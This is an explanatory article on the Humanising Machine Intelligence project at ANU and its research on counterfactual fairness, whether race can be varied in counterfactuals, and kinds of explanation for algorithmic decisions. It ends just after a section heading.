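# Fairness, Explanation and Counterfactuals: Research of the Humanising Machine Intelligence Project at the Australian National University

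## The project and the concepts its papers use

Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) is a research project at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists study how algorithms make decisions that affect people, and what would make those decisions fair and legitimate. Four teams pitched for a single grant from ANU's Grand Challenges scheme in September 2018, according to Higher Education Whisperer's blog post from that evening, *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018). HMI won, and ANU launched the project in August 2019 under the philosopher Seth Lazar, with more than A$1.5 million a year for at least three years. A year later, ANU said the project had ten chief investigators, nine research fellows and three doctoral students.

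Lazar later founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, a separate group that started at ANU in April 2022 and, by its own account, moved to Johns Hopkins University in January 2025. The computer scientist Lexing Xie was directing HMI by 2023, when UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023) reported that HMI had more than 40 members. HMI's present status is unclear. ANU's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* page still lists the project and gives no end date. Xie now directs the broader ANU Integrated AI Network, whose site does not present the network as HMI's successor.

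The papers have different ties to the project. HMI funded *The Ethical Gravity Thesis* (2021), in which Klein and Atoosa Kasirzadeh claim that ethical problems in a system's goals or formulation should be expected to persist at every lower level of its design. Kasirzadeh, listed as a former HMI researcher in the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Past Academic Staff*, wrote *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) with Andrew Smart of Google. They thank HMI's members for comments but mention no HMI grant. The preprint of Kasirzadeh's *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021), on kinds of explanation, lists ANU as one of two affiliations and names no funder. Kasirzadeh also presented joint work on standards of transparency at an HMI seminar, and Lazar was among those who commented on it.

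### Two accounts of counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had some fact been different. Suzy, for example, throws a rock at a window and the window shatters. "If Suzy had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered" seems plainly true, but nobody can check it by observation, because Suzy did throw the rock. Complaints of discrimination often have the same form. Kasirzadeh and Smart compare Suzy's case with that of Nora, a Latina applicant who does not get a place, and ask whether she would have got one had she not been Latina.

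The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the possible-worlds account, on which a counterfactual is true if its outcome holds in the worlds most similar to ours where its supposition holds. A possible world is a complete way that things might have gone. To evaluate the sentence about Suzy, we consider the worlds in which she does not throw and pick out those most similar to ours. In those worlds Suzy keeps hold of the rock, the glass is as thin as it actually was, and the window does not break. In other worlds she does not throw but a hailstone breaks the window. Those worlds are less similar to ours, because no hailstone actually fell.

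In Lewis's guidance on the ranking, the first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature, and the second is to keep as much of history as possible exactly as it was. Avoiding small, local violations comes third, and approximate similarity in particular facts comes last. A world that matches ours until the moment of the throw, when Suzy's hand fails to open, ranks high because it keeps the whole past and requires only one small, local violation. Kasirzadeh and Smart use a looser version, in which the worlds need only be close enough. They think it underlies most counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what difference in their data would have changed a decision.

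The second account comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and uses a causal model, a set of variables and equations stating how each variable depends on others. Some of the variables are background variables, which nothing else in the model causes. The rest are observable, and each has its own equation. For the window, let $T$ be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, and let $W$ be 1 if the window shatters. Two background variables complete the model: $U_T$, whether Suzy is minded to throw, and $U_W$, whether the glass is thin enough to break. The equations are

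$$T = U_T, \qquad W = T \times U_W.$$

Both $T$ and $W$ were in fact 1, so both background variables must have been 1. We then replace the equation for $T$ with $T = 0$, as if someone from outside had held Suzy's arm. Pearl calls this an intervention. The glass is as thin as before, so $W = 0 \times 1 = 0$, the window doesn't break, and the counterfactual is true.

Now suppose a friend stands beside Suzy, ready to throw if she does not. The model needs another variable for the friend. When $T$ is set to 0, the friend throws and the window still shatters, so the counterfactual is now false, even though Suzy's rock broke the window. A modeller who did not know about the friend would get this wrong, and could not detect the mistake from the record of what happened, which shows only one throw and one broken window.

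Kasirzadeh and Smart find the same procedure in both accounts: settle which facts to hold fixed, change the one in question, and see what follows. The possible-worlds account leaves the choice of fixed facts to a judgement of similarity, whereas a causal model specifies them in equations that others can inspect. But Kusner, Loftus and colleagues concede in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, so the assumptions behind a counterfactual are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

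### Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

Researchers on algorithmic fairness start from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or gender that decisions may not legally or morally be based on. Most of their definitions of fairness concern groups. Group fairness means that some statistic of an algorithm's decisions is approximately equal across groups. For example, demographic parity requires a law school to admit the same share of applicants from each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to admit the same share of those applicants in each group who would succeed.

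A system can do well on such statistics and still treat individuals unfairly. A school that admits 30 of every 100 applicants from each group satisfies demographic parity even if it picks the 30 on merit in one group and by lottery in the other. The statistics also conflict with one another. If the outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both equality of opportunity and predictive parity, the requirement that a given prediction be right equally often in each group.

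Individual fairness, in the version that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires an algorithm to give similar predictions to similar individuals. A numerical measure of distance between people defines "similar". Whoever applies the definition must choose this measure, which is difficult. They must decide, for example, whether two applicants with the same exam score count as similar if one of them had private coaching.

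Kusner and colleagues proposed to answer such questions with a causal model. They also criticized group statistics that treat the recorded outcome as ground truth. Suppose prejudiced employers reject qualified members of one group, who then default on loans because they have no wages. A lender who accurately predicts those defaults passes on the effects of the employers' prejudice.

### Counterfactual fairness

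Counterfactual fairness is the requirement that a prediction about a person be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Kasirzadeh and Smart call it the most popular way of making sense of individual fairness. In Kusner and colleagues' notation, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every $x$ and $a$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

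for every prediction $y$ and every value $a'$ that the protected attribute can take.

An invented law school illustrates the symbols. Each applicant takes an entrance exam and has an ability that the school cannot observe. The exam score equals ability for group 0 and ability plus 10 for group 1, say because only group 1's schools teach the exam's format. The law school admits anyone who scores 65 or more.

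| Symbol | Meaning | At the invented law school |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | The protected attribute | Group, 0 or 1 |
| $X$ | The person's other observed attributes | Exam score |
| $U$ | Background variables, which nobody observes | Ability |
| $\hat{Y}$ | The prediction, or the decision that follows from it | Admit or reject |
| $x$, $a$ | The values that $X$ and $A$ actually have | A score of 60, group 0 |
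| $a'$ | Another value that $A$ could have | Group 1 |
| $A \leftarrow a'$ | The intervention that sets $A$ to $a'$ | Moving the applicant to group 1 |

$P$ stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". $Y$, without the hat, is the outcome the school wants to predict, such as success in the course. The formula does not include $Y$, so it does not require the predictions to be accurate.

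The school rejects an applicant from group 0 who scores 60. To work out what it would have done had the same person been in group 1, we follow three steps that Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the background variable from the evidence. A score of 60 in group 0 means an ability of 60.
2. Change the attribute. Set the group to 1 and leave ability at 60.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute. The score becomes 60 + 10 = 70, which is over the line, and the school admits the applicant.

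The probability of rejection is 1 on the left of the formula and 0 on the right, so the school's rule is not counterfactually fair. Most applicants would get the same decision in either group. The exceptions are those with an ability of at least 55 and below 65, who are admitted if they belong to group 1 and rejected otherwise.

If the school decides on ability alone, the third step returns the same decision for both groups at any pass mark, because the second step does not change ability. The applicant fails in both groups with a pass mark of 65 and passes in both with a pass mark of 55. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that do not depend on the protected attribute, directly or through other variables. The definition does not determine which pass mark is right, and a school that rejected everybody would also satisfy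 it.

The school has to know each applicant's group to work out their ability, because it must take 10 points off the scores of group 1. Hiding the group from the algorithm, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, would leave the original unfair rule unchanged. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car overcharges members of that race. Fitting a linear model to both colour and race avoids this, because the model can adjust for the effect of race on colour.

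The condition $A = a$ on the right-hand side of the formula describes the applicant as they actually are, and is used in the first step to infer ability. Kusner and colleagues have $A = a$ on both sides, as does the restatement in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field. Kasirzadeh and Smart print $A = a'$ on the right, which turns the formula into a comparison of two different people. Someone in group 1 with a score of 60 has an ability of only 50. The school's 65-point rule rejects both that person and the original applicant, so the unfair rule would pass the altered test. A rule that admits everyone with an ability of 55 or more would fail the test, although it is counterfactually fair. The change appears to be a misprint, since their text describes a counterfactual version of the same person, and their argument does not depend on it.

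*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) notes that fairness in this sense need not produce fairness between groups. A rule based on ability admits equal shares of two groups if ability has the same distribution in both, but the shares can differ if it does not. A rule can also be unfair in this sense even if changing the attribute makes no difference on average. Kusner and colleagues point out that an algorithm could discriminate strongly against half of a population and strongly in favour of the other half, yet have an average effect of zero.

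They tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the score on the law school entrance exam. Their model has an unobserved variable, the student's knowledge, which they assume to be independent of race and sex. Knowledge, race and sex together influence the earlier grades, the exam score and the first-year grade. A predictor that used every observed variable had a typical error (root-mean-square) of 0.873, and one without race and sex had 0.894. A fair predictor that used only inferred knowledge had an error of 0.929. A second fair predictor, which used the part of each student's grades and exam score that race and sex did not account for, had 0.918. The fair predictors' errors were thus about 5 to 6 per cent higher than that of the predictor that used every observed variable.

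Kusner and colleagues then generated data from the model, both with the students' actual race and sex and with these changed. The predictions of the first two predictors shifted when race changed but barely changed when sex did, because the fitted model has only a weak link from sex to grades and exam scores. The test assumes that the model is true, so it can detect a predictor that breaks the definition within the model, but it is not evidence that American law students differ in the way the model supposes.

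In the second of the three steps, the model also treats race as a variable that one can change without changing the student's knowledge. This is harmless for the group labels in an invented law school, but Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that it makes sense for race.

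## Whether a person's race can be changed in a counterfactual

To evaluate "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission", we have to compare the actual Nora with a version of her who is not Latina. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask what exactly we would be changing. They argue by elimination:

1. To suppose that Nora is not Latina, we must first say what race is.
2. Racial sceptics hold that races do not exist. If they are right, there is nothing to change.
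3. Social constructivism about race is the view that races are real but are products of history, power and social practice, not of biology. On this view race "arguably" cannot vary on its own.
4. That leaves the view that race is a biological attribute, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject.

The biological view sorts people into a few groups by inherited features such as skin colour, hair texture and eye shape, and ties each group to a region. Kasirzadeh and Smart call this view scientifically outdated and warn that using it might strengthen the associations that injustice has produced. Sceptics agree that the biological view is wrong and conclude that we should drop the idea of race, while constructivists want to keep it. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, for instance, understands races as groups marked by ancestry and appearance and by their place in a hierarchy of power, and she keeps the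 concept because it is useful for fighting that hierarchy.

Kasirzadeh and Smart hedge their conclusion, saying that the biological view of race is "perhaps" the only one counterfactual fairness can use, and that social categories "most often" may not be changeable in a counterfactual. They expect similar arguments to work for gender, with some modifications.

### Earlier critics

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, argued in 2018 that counterfactual tests are the wrong way to detect discrimination. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) retells one of her examples. In an imagined society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who concluded that capes make people step aside would have misunderstood the custom, because people give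 way to Royals and the cape only identifies them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turned this into an objection to causal models. These models assume modularity, meaning that one can alter each mechanism without changing the others. Holding Suzy's arm, for example, does not affect how easily the glass breaks. Suppose a model has one arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and another to believing in papal infallibility. Modularity would let us move all Catholics from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a temple while "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the Mass and the Pope help constitute Catholicism, much as hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule.

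Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about sex, using the case of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, although the rates within departments were roughly equal. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments. Pearl's diagram of the case shows choice of department as an effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the tendency for more men than women to go into mathematics is part of the social meaning of sex, so a model that removes it no longer models sex as we know it.

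Kasirzadeh and Smart share these critics' perspective. They list three contributions as new: an analysis of the vague notion of similarity between possible worlds, an extension of the criticism from causal models to counterfactuals generally, and a table of questions for people who build such systems. The elimination argument is not among them. They consider counterfactuals essential to some causal inferences and do not reject them all. They also do not say that race should never figure in research. They note that medicine and public health accept its use in some work, such as studies of prostate cancer screening, but add that they are reporting this practice, not promoting it.

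### Perceived race

Kusner and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They think it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, and they treat a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. One of these is a change in perceived race. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), Greiner and Rubin had already proposed studying perceptions of race and sex instead of the traits themselves.

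The best-known experiment of this kind is a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded Black or white. Résumés with white names received 50 per cent more callbacks, as Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) report in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, and a better résumé helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names.

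Kasirzadeh and Smart reply to Kusner and colleagues that there is "no universally agreed-upon perception of race", so we must settle what race is before we can talk about perceiving it. This confuses a theory of race with the perception of one person's race. An employer can see the name Jamal and throw the résumé away without having a theory of race, and an experimenter can count the callbacks without one.

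Racial sceptics, who deny that races exist, can also accept counterfactuals that change what race a person is perceived to be. There have never been any witches, but some women would have lived longer if their neighbours had not taken them for witches. Similarly, a sceptic can say that Nora would have got her place if the school had not taken her for Latina.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) make a better objection in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They cite studies in which Black-sounding names also triggered beliefs about a person's social class and criminal record. The experimenter should let those beliefs vary with the name if they are part of perceiving someone as Black, and hold them constant if they are separate. Researchers who think the beliefs are part of the perception but still hold them constant are relying, often without saying so, on a view about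 which differences in treatment are unfair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not think that testing for discrimination is impossible, but they want researchers to state and defend these assumptions.

Another weakness of the reply from Kusner and colleagues is that their own definition requires more than a change in perception. In their law-school model, race influences grades and exam scores that students earned before any admissions officer saw their names, so changing what the officer believes cannot change them. Weinberger similarly argues against Greiner and Rubin that an employer's perception of a candidate's race may explain why she is not hired, but does not explain why she has the qualifications she has.

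For an algorithm, the nearest equivalent of perceived race is whatever its input records or reveals about race. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer looks only at the colour of the car. It would charge the same price whatever race was recorded in the customer's file, so it would pass a test that changed only that entry, but its prices are not counterfactually fair.

### Constructivist accounts of race as a cause

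The elimination argument depends most heavily on its step about constructivism, to which Kasirzadeh and Smart give only two sentences. They argue that constructivists use the concept of race to fight injustice, so race arguably cannot be varied apart from that purpose. But people's reasons for keeping a concept do not determine whether the thing it describes can vary. Citizenship, for example, is a product of law and history, yet a ceremony can change it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point about modularity is a stronger reason because it is specific to race, which may consist partly of the things a modeller wants to hold fixed.

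Some constructivists had already allowed for causal claims about race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, describe race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can vary even though they cannot vary the whole. A researcher can show people a racial cue, such as a name, or compare members of one group who differ in a single element. Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, is blunter in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, and uses the word "zombie" for the argument that no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many aspects and no obvious intervention controls them all. That inference is a bad one, but Kasirzadeh and Smart's hedged conclusion does not go so far.

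Weinberger thinks that Sen and Wasow leave out why an experimenter changes a name in one way and not another. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth records, then surveyed people to check that they associated each name with the intended race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names, because respondents did not recognise them as such. A name was useful to them only if an employer could infer something about race from it, so Weinberger regards names as signals of race and not as parts of it.

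What Weinberger calls a signal manipulation involves a category $C$ (race), a signal $S$ (the name) and an outcome $Y$ (a callback). The experimenter leaves $C$ as it is, gives $S$ the value it would have had if $C$ had been different, and checks whether $Y$ changes. Weinberger compares this with testing how authenticity affects a painting's price. Authenticity is valuable only because of social conventions. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how its price changes, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

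Researchers can also use signals of race other than names, and they need not alter the signal directly. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity in daylight is evidence that officers use race in deciding whom to stop.

The method breaks down when too many things act as signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics commissioned a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's words with her gestures and a woman did the same for Donald Trump. Many spectators liked the male Clinton less than the real one, partly because he smiled so much. This doesn't show that Clinton faced no discrimination, because people read a smile differently on a man. A fairer test would have him smile less, but then other gestures would need changing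 too, and it is hard to say where to stop. Weinberger concludes that treating race or gender as a cause makes sense in narrow, well-defined cases, such as an employer's response to a résumé, but may not in others.

On this account we can ask whether the school rejected Nora because it identified her as Latina. That is different from asking whether she would have got in had she lived her whole life as someone of another race, and the biological view of race would not make this second question much more useful. Weinberger cites a thought experiment by Alexandre Marcellesi, in which someone alters a foetus's genes to change the future child's race. Even if that made sense, the person would probably have led a different life and might never have applied. So the biological view, the last one that Kasirzadeh and Smart reject, does not supply the counterfactual that a complaint of discrimination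 needs.

Mossé and colleagues answer the modularity objection with the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it does so because the object is crimson or because it is red. Changing the object from red to blue requires changing one shade to another, such as crimson to cyan, but nobody concludes from this that redness has no effects. Similarly, they argue, race causes an outcome if changing a person's race, by changing the features and social relations that constitute it, changes the outcome. Race and its constituents belong in two linked models at different levels of detail, so there is no need to vary one while holding the other fixed.

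This works only if the modeller specifies which lower-level facts correspond to which race. Several lower-level changes may count as the same change of race but have different effects, and Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing among them takes normative judgement. Their account therefore counters the claim that constructivists cannot vary race, but it supports Kasirzadeh and Smart's demand that modellers say what they take race to be. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause.

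### Swapping names in a prompt

Swapping the name in a prompt to a language model is also a signal manipulation. The tester submits two copies of an application that differ only in the name and compares the answers. One advantage over Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment is that the tester can give both copies to the same model in separate sessions and repeat each test many times to average out random variation.

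Swapping the name on an application changes only the text. The applicant's schooling and exam scores stay the same, including any effect race had on them, so a model could treat the two copies identically and still be counterfactually unfair. Other details may also still indicate the applicant's race. A degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, suggests that the applicant is Black even if the new name is Greg. If the model's answers do differ, it may be responding to class as well as race, since names can suggest both.

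Some testers might prefer to state the applicant's race outright, but this is a different test from swapping names and may give a different result. Real applications may also convey race only indirectly, and a test that states it would then be a poor guide to how the model treats them.

### What stays fixed

Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness holds fixed only what does not causally depend on race. In the invented law school, for example, moving the applicant to group 1 raises the exam score from 60 to 70. Nora could likewise have different grades and a different address in the counterfactual. Kasirzadeh and Smart depart from this definition when they say that counterfactual fairness supposes a change of race while "everything else remains the same" about the person.

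Pearl wrote that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, describes the view that this question treats race as mere skin type. Yet holding qualifications fixed can be reasonable if the question is only what this employer did. As Weinberger points out, doing so rests on the normative assumption that an employer who considers those qualifications is not thereby discriminating.

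Later in their paper, Kasirzadeh and Smart do consider the correct definition, and ask how we can know what does not depend on race. This is a harder question for Kusner and colleagues, whose law-school model assumes that a student's knowledge is independent of race. A constructivist who thinks that unequal schooling is part of what makes races what they are has reason to doubt that assumption. If knowledge does depend on race, the model has to hold fixed something deeper, such as the ability to acquire knowledge, and the same doubt may arise about that. If more of Nora's traits depend on race, fewer can be held fixed to make the counterfactual Nora a version of her.

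Joshua Loftus, another of Kusner's co-authors, has since accepted part of the criticism. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), he, Julia Stoyanovich and a colleague grant that interventions on race may not fit the formalism of causal models. They propose "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which a person's race stays the same and the initial conditions differ. For Nora, a Latina applicant, the question becomes what would have had to be different earlier for her to be admitted.

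### Later disputes about counterfactual fairness

Rahmattalabi and Xiang defend causal methods in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022). In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan and colleagues ask whether policies that obey causal fairness rules are Pareto dominated, meaning that at least one decision-maker prefers some feasible alternative and none likes it less. They consider decision-makers who value diversity to different degrees but otherwise want similar things. For these decision-makers, any policy that is not dominated sets a threshold for each group, so if a fairness rule forces a school into some other pattern of admissions, the school's policy is dominated.

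Researchers also dispute whether counterfactual fairness is a new idea. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it is basically equivalent to demographic parity. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest case, where the protected attribute is independent of the background variables and the predictor uses only those variables. The disagreement is over whether demographic parity also implies counterfactual fairness.

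Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and build a causal model that uses the predictor's output as the background variable. Changing a person's group in this model doesn't change the output, so the predictor counts as counterfactually fair. By this reasoning, even the school that picks on merit in one group and by lottery in the other would qualify. Silva objects that a variable invented for the proof need not correspond to any real cause.

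Silva's counterexample can be adapted to the invented law school. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. The school's rule measures how far each applicant scores above or below their own group's average, which satisfies demographic parity. An applicant from group 0 with a score of 60 is one standard deviation above average. If everyone would keep the same relative position in the other group, this applicant would score 70 there, and the rule is counterfactually fair. But if people's positions in the two groups have a correlation of only 0.5, the applicant's expected score in group 1 is 65, half a standard deviation above average, and the rule is not fair in this sense. The school cannot tell from its data which is true, because nobody sits the exam as a member of both groups.

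## What an explanation of an algorithm's decision must contain

A bank's algorithm rejects Nora's mortgage application. She earns $40,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000. This is a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues introduced this form of explanation in 2017, partly so that people would know what to change before applying again. The bank can give such an explanation without revealing how its algorithm works.

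Kasirzadeh and Smart compare the explanation about income with another, that Nora would have got the loan if she had not been Latina. The two have the same grammar, but the first gives her an income to aim for, while the second, if true, gives her grounds for a complaint. The bank can check the first by entering an income of 60,000 and running the algorithm again. It cannot check the second by changing an entry for race, because machine-learning systems are good at inferring race from other data (Lazar 2022, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*).

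Whether Nora would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000 may depend on how she came to earn it. Suppose the algorithm also counts how long an applicant has held her current job. If Nora had earned $60,000 because of a pay rise, she would have got the loan. If she had earned it by changing employers last month, the algorithm might still have refused her. Rerunning the algorithm with only her income changed tests just the pay rise, because it leaves her time in the job the same.

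### Which worlds count as similar

Kasirzadeh and Smart's second argument, after the one about what race is, is about this choice of what to hold fixed. On the possible-worlds account, the choice depends on judging how similar other worlds are to the actual one. They argue that "similar" is vague, and that the same counterfactual can be true or false depending on how the worlds are ordered.

The example comes from the philosopher Kit Fine. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, assuming the button worked. But a world in which Nixon presses the button and a wire fails is much more like ours than one in which the missiles fly, which would differ from ours for the whole of later history. If the truth of a counterfactual depends on what happens in the world most like ours overall, the wire fails and the counterfactual is false.

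Lewis devised his four criteria for ranking worlds to answer this example. The world with the faulty wire needs an extra small violation of natural law to stop the signal. Even then it resembles the actual world only approximately, because Nixon still remembers pressing the button and his fingerprint is still on it, and approximate similarity is the least important criterion. Erasing every such trace would take a large violation, the worst kind of departure. The world with the holocaust therefore counts as closer, and the counterfactual is true.

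Kasirzadeh and Smart list Lewis's criteria and then present the Nixon case as a difficulty, without mentioning that Lewis wrote the criteria in reply to that case. The case proves that everyday resemblance is the wrong measure, which Lewis accepted, but not that every ordering is arbitrary.

They make a stronger point when they ask how to apply the criteria to social categories, a question they leave to further research. Lewis's ranking favours worlds that share our history for as long as possible. We could keep history unchanged until the morning of Nora's application and then alter her form, but she would still be Latina. If being Latina depends on ancestry, the other world has to diverge from ours before she is born, and little in her life will match exactly after that. We could then use only approximate similarity to judge whether this other Nora earns $40,000. Lewis gave approximate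 similarity little or no weight, so his criteria, which settle the case of the button, give us almost no help with Nora's.

Causal models do not remove the difficulty. Pearl argues that people can agree on what is similar because they experience the same world and share a mental model of its causes. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that this is speculative psychology, and that people see society from different standpoints and so build different models. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who earns at least $60,000. One modeller thinks discrimination by employers has lowered Nora's pay, draws an arrow from race to income, and estimates that she would otherwise earn $62,000. In this model she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina. Another modeller leaves the arrow out. In that model she would still earn $40,000 and the bank would still refuse her, so the counterfactual is false.

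Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that no causal model captures absolutely objective relations in the world, but the disagreement between the two modellers doesn't support so strong a claim. Whether employers underpay people like Nora is a factual question, and evidence can count against one of the modellers. Both may also be right, if the second knows about the employers but is asking only what this bank did. Either way, nobody can assess the counterfactual without seeing the model behind it.

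### Ten questions for designers

Kasirzadeh and Smart's practical proposal is a table of ten questions to answer before using counterfactuals about social categories. Applied to Nora, the main ones are these:

- What do the designers take being Latina to be, why do they hold that view, and whom did they consult?
- Are they using possible worlds or a causal model, and does the verdict on Nora change if they switch?
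- What do they hold fixed about her, and what justifies holding it fixed?
- What do they lose by turning her race into a variable?
- Does the way race works in society conflict with the assumptions they need in order to vary it?
- Could their view of race hinder efforts against racial injustice?

Kasirzadeh and Smart hope that a conversation between disciplines will settle whether to use counterfactuals in a given case, but they name no answer to the table's questions that would rule counterfactuals out. A designer could find that the two approaches give opposite verdicts on Nora, record this, and proceed anyway. Some of the questions could easily be turned into rules, for instance that a bank may not rely on a counterfactual when two defensible models disagree about it. As it stands, the table is closer to a disclosure form, and it will help only if someone with the power to object reads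 the answers.

### Reasons, values and stakeholders

In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh asks what else an explanation could contain. In the paper's example, a company rejects a job applicant, Nora, on the recommendation of a deep neural network it trained on labelled CVs to predict how well applicants will perform.

Most technical work on explainable AI produces feature-based explanations, which relate one output of a model to particular features of the input. Kasirzadeh distinguishes three kinds. A correlational explanation picks out features associated with the output, such as how long Nora stayed in earlier jobs. A causal explanation identifies features that made a difference to the output, and counterfactual explanations belong to this kind. An example-based explanation compares Nora with someone else, such as Aron, whom the company hired and who has a very similar CV but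 stayed longer in his job.

These explanations all take the network as given. Kasirzadeh wants to add three kinds of design explanation, which cite choices made in building the model. A training data explanation describes the cases the network learned from. A network trained only on applicants under 24 will have learned different patterns from one trained on applicants of all ages. A representational explanation describes which features represent a person and how the company measured them. A mathematical and optimality explanation cites the learning method and the quantity the network optimises, such as a low probability of quitting.

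Her framework links each of these six "reasons" to the value judgements behind it and to the people who need it. She uses an existing list of stakeholders, such as a system's creators and operators and the subjects of its decisions, and adds "normativity thinkers", meaning ethicists, philosophers, social scientists and other critics.

| Kind of explanation | What it might tell Nora | Judgements behind it | Who needs it |
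|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | Short stays in earlier jobs go with low scores | Which statistical assumptions to make, and whether to read a correlation as a cause | Decision subjects, operators |
| Causal | A longer stay would have raised her score | Which features one can meaningfully change | Designers, normativity thinkers |
| Example-based | Aron, with a longer stay, got the job | Whom to compare her with | Decision subjects, normativity thinkers |
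| Training data | The network learned only from applicants under 24 | Whom to include, and which errors matter most | Creators, data subjects, normativity thinkers |
| Representational | Age, length of stay, education and gender stand for her | What matters about a person, and whether numbers can capture it | Creators, normativity thinkers |
| Mathematical and optimality | The network favours people unlikely to quit | What to optimise, and whether statistics should decide at all | Designers, normativity thinkers |

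The best argument for design explanations is that they can show what information the network never received. Suppose Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances, and her society thinks this should count in hiring, but none of the four features records it. A representational explanation would reveal this omission. A feature-based explanation would not, because it can only rank or vary the features the network has. The choice of measure also matters. For example, one health-care algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs.

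Training data involve a judgement about what philosophers call inductive risk. No amount of evidence makes a prediction certain, so the company has to decide whether it would rather reject good applicants or hire bad ones, and it cannot decide this on accuracy alone. Comparisons raise the reference class problem. One proposal is to compare Nora with the narrowest group for which there are adequate statistics, but someone must still decide what is adequate. Kasirzadeh also warns that a company can use a simple comparison with one other person to hide the factors that mattered.

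Her case for mathematical explanations is weaker. In an example she borrows from the philosophy of science, a mother fails to share 23 stones she cannot break equally among three children because 3 does not divide 23. Kasirzadeh argues that mathematical facts about the network likewise help to explain Nora's rejection. But the company used the same mathematics on Aron, so it cannot by itself explain why he got the job and she did not. It can explain that the network penalises short stays at all because somebody chose to predict quitting.

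Kasirzadeh also uses counterfactuals to support the design kinds of explanation. If the company had used other training data or optimised another quantity, the network might have recommended Nora. These counterfactuals avoid the problem with counterfactuals about race because they don't require anyone to imagine a different Nora. Engineers can train a second network on applicants of all ages and give it Nora's CV.

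Kasirzadeh also asks whether a statistical method should make such decisions at all. In 2019 a judge in Rhode Island dismissed a speeding charge against a 96-year-old man who had been driving his sick son to the doctor, saying he was "a good man". Kasirzadeh doubts that a deep neural network could learn to weigh such considerations. Language models can now read the man's story and give the same reason for leniency, so her example no longer shows a clear limit on what networks can take into account, but that doesn't settle whether a court should let one decide.

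At one point Kasirzadeh conflates explanation and justification. Suppose the network rejected Nora because she is a woman. Kasirzadeh says that this explanation, even if true and easy to understand, is not a good one, since gender should not have counted. But Nora needs this explanation if she wants to challenge the decision. Lazar distinguishes explanation, which concerns how and why a decision came about, from justification, which concerns whether it was permissible. On his view, we may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified.

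### Whether six kinds are too many

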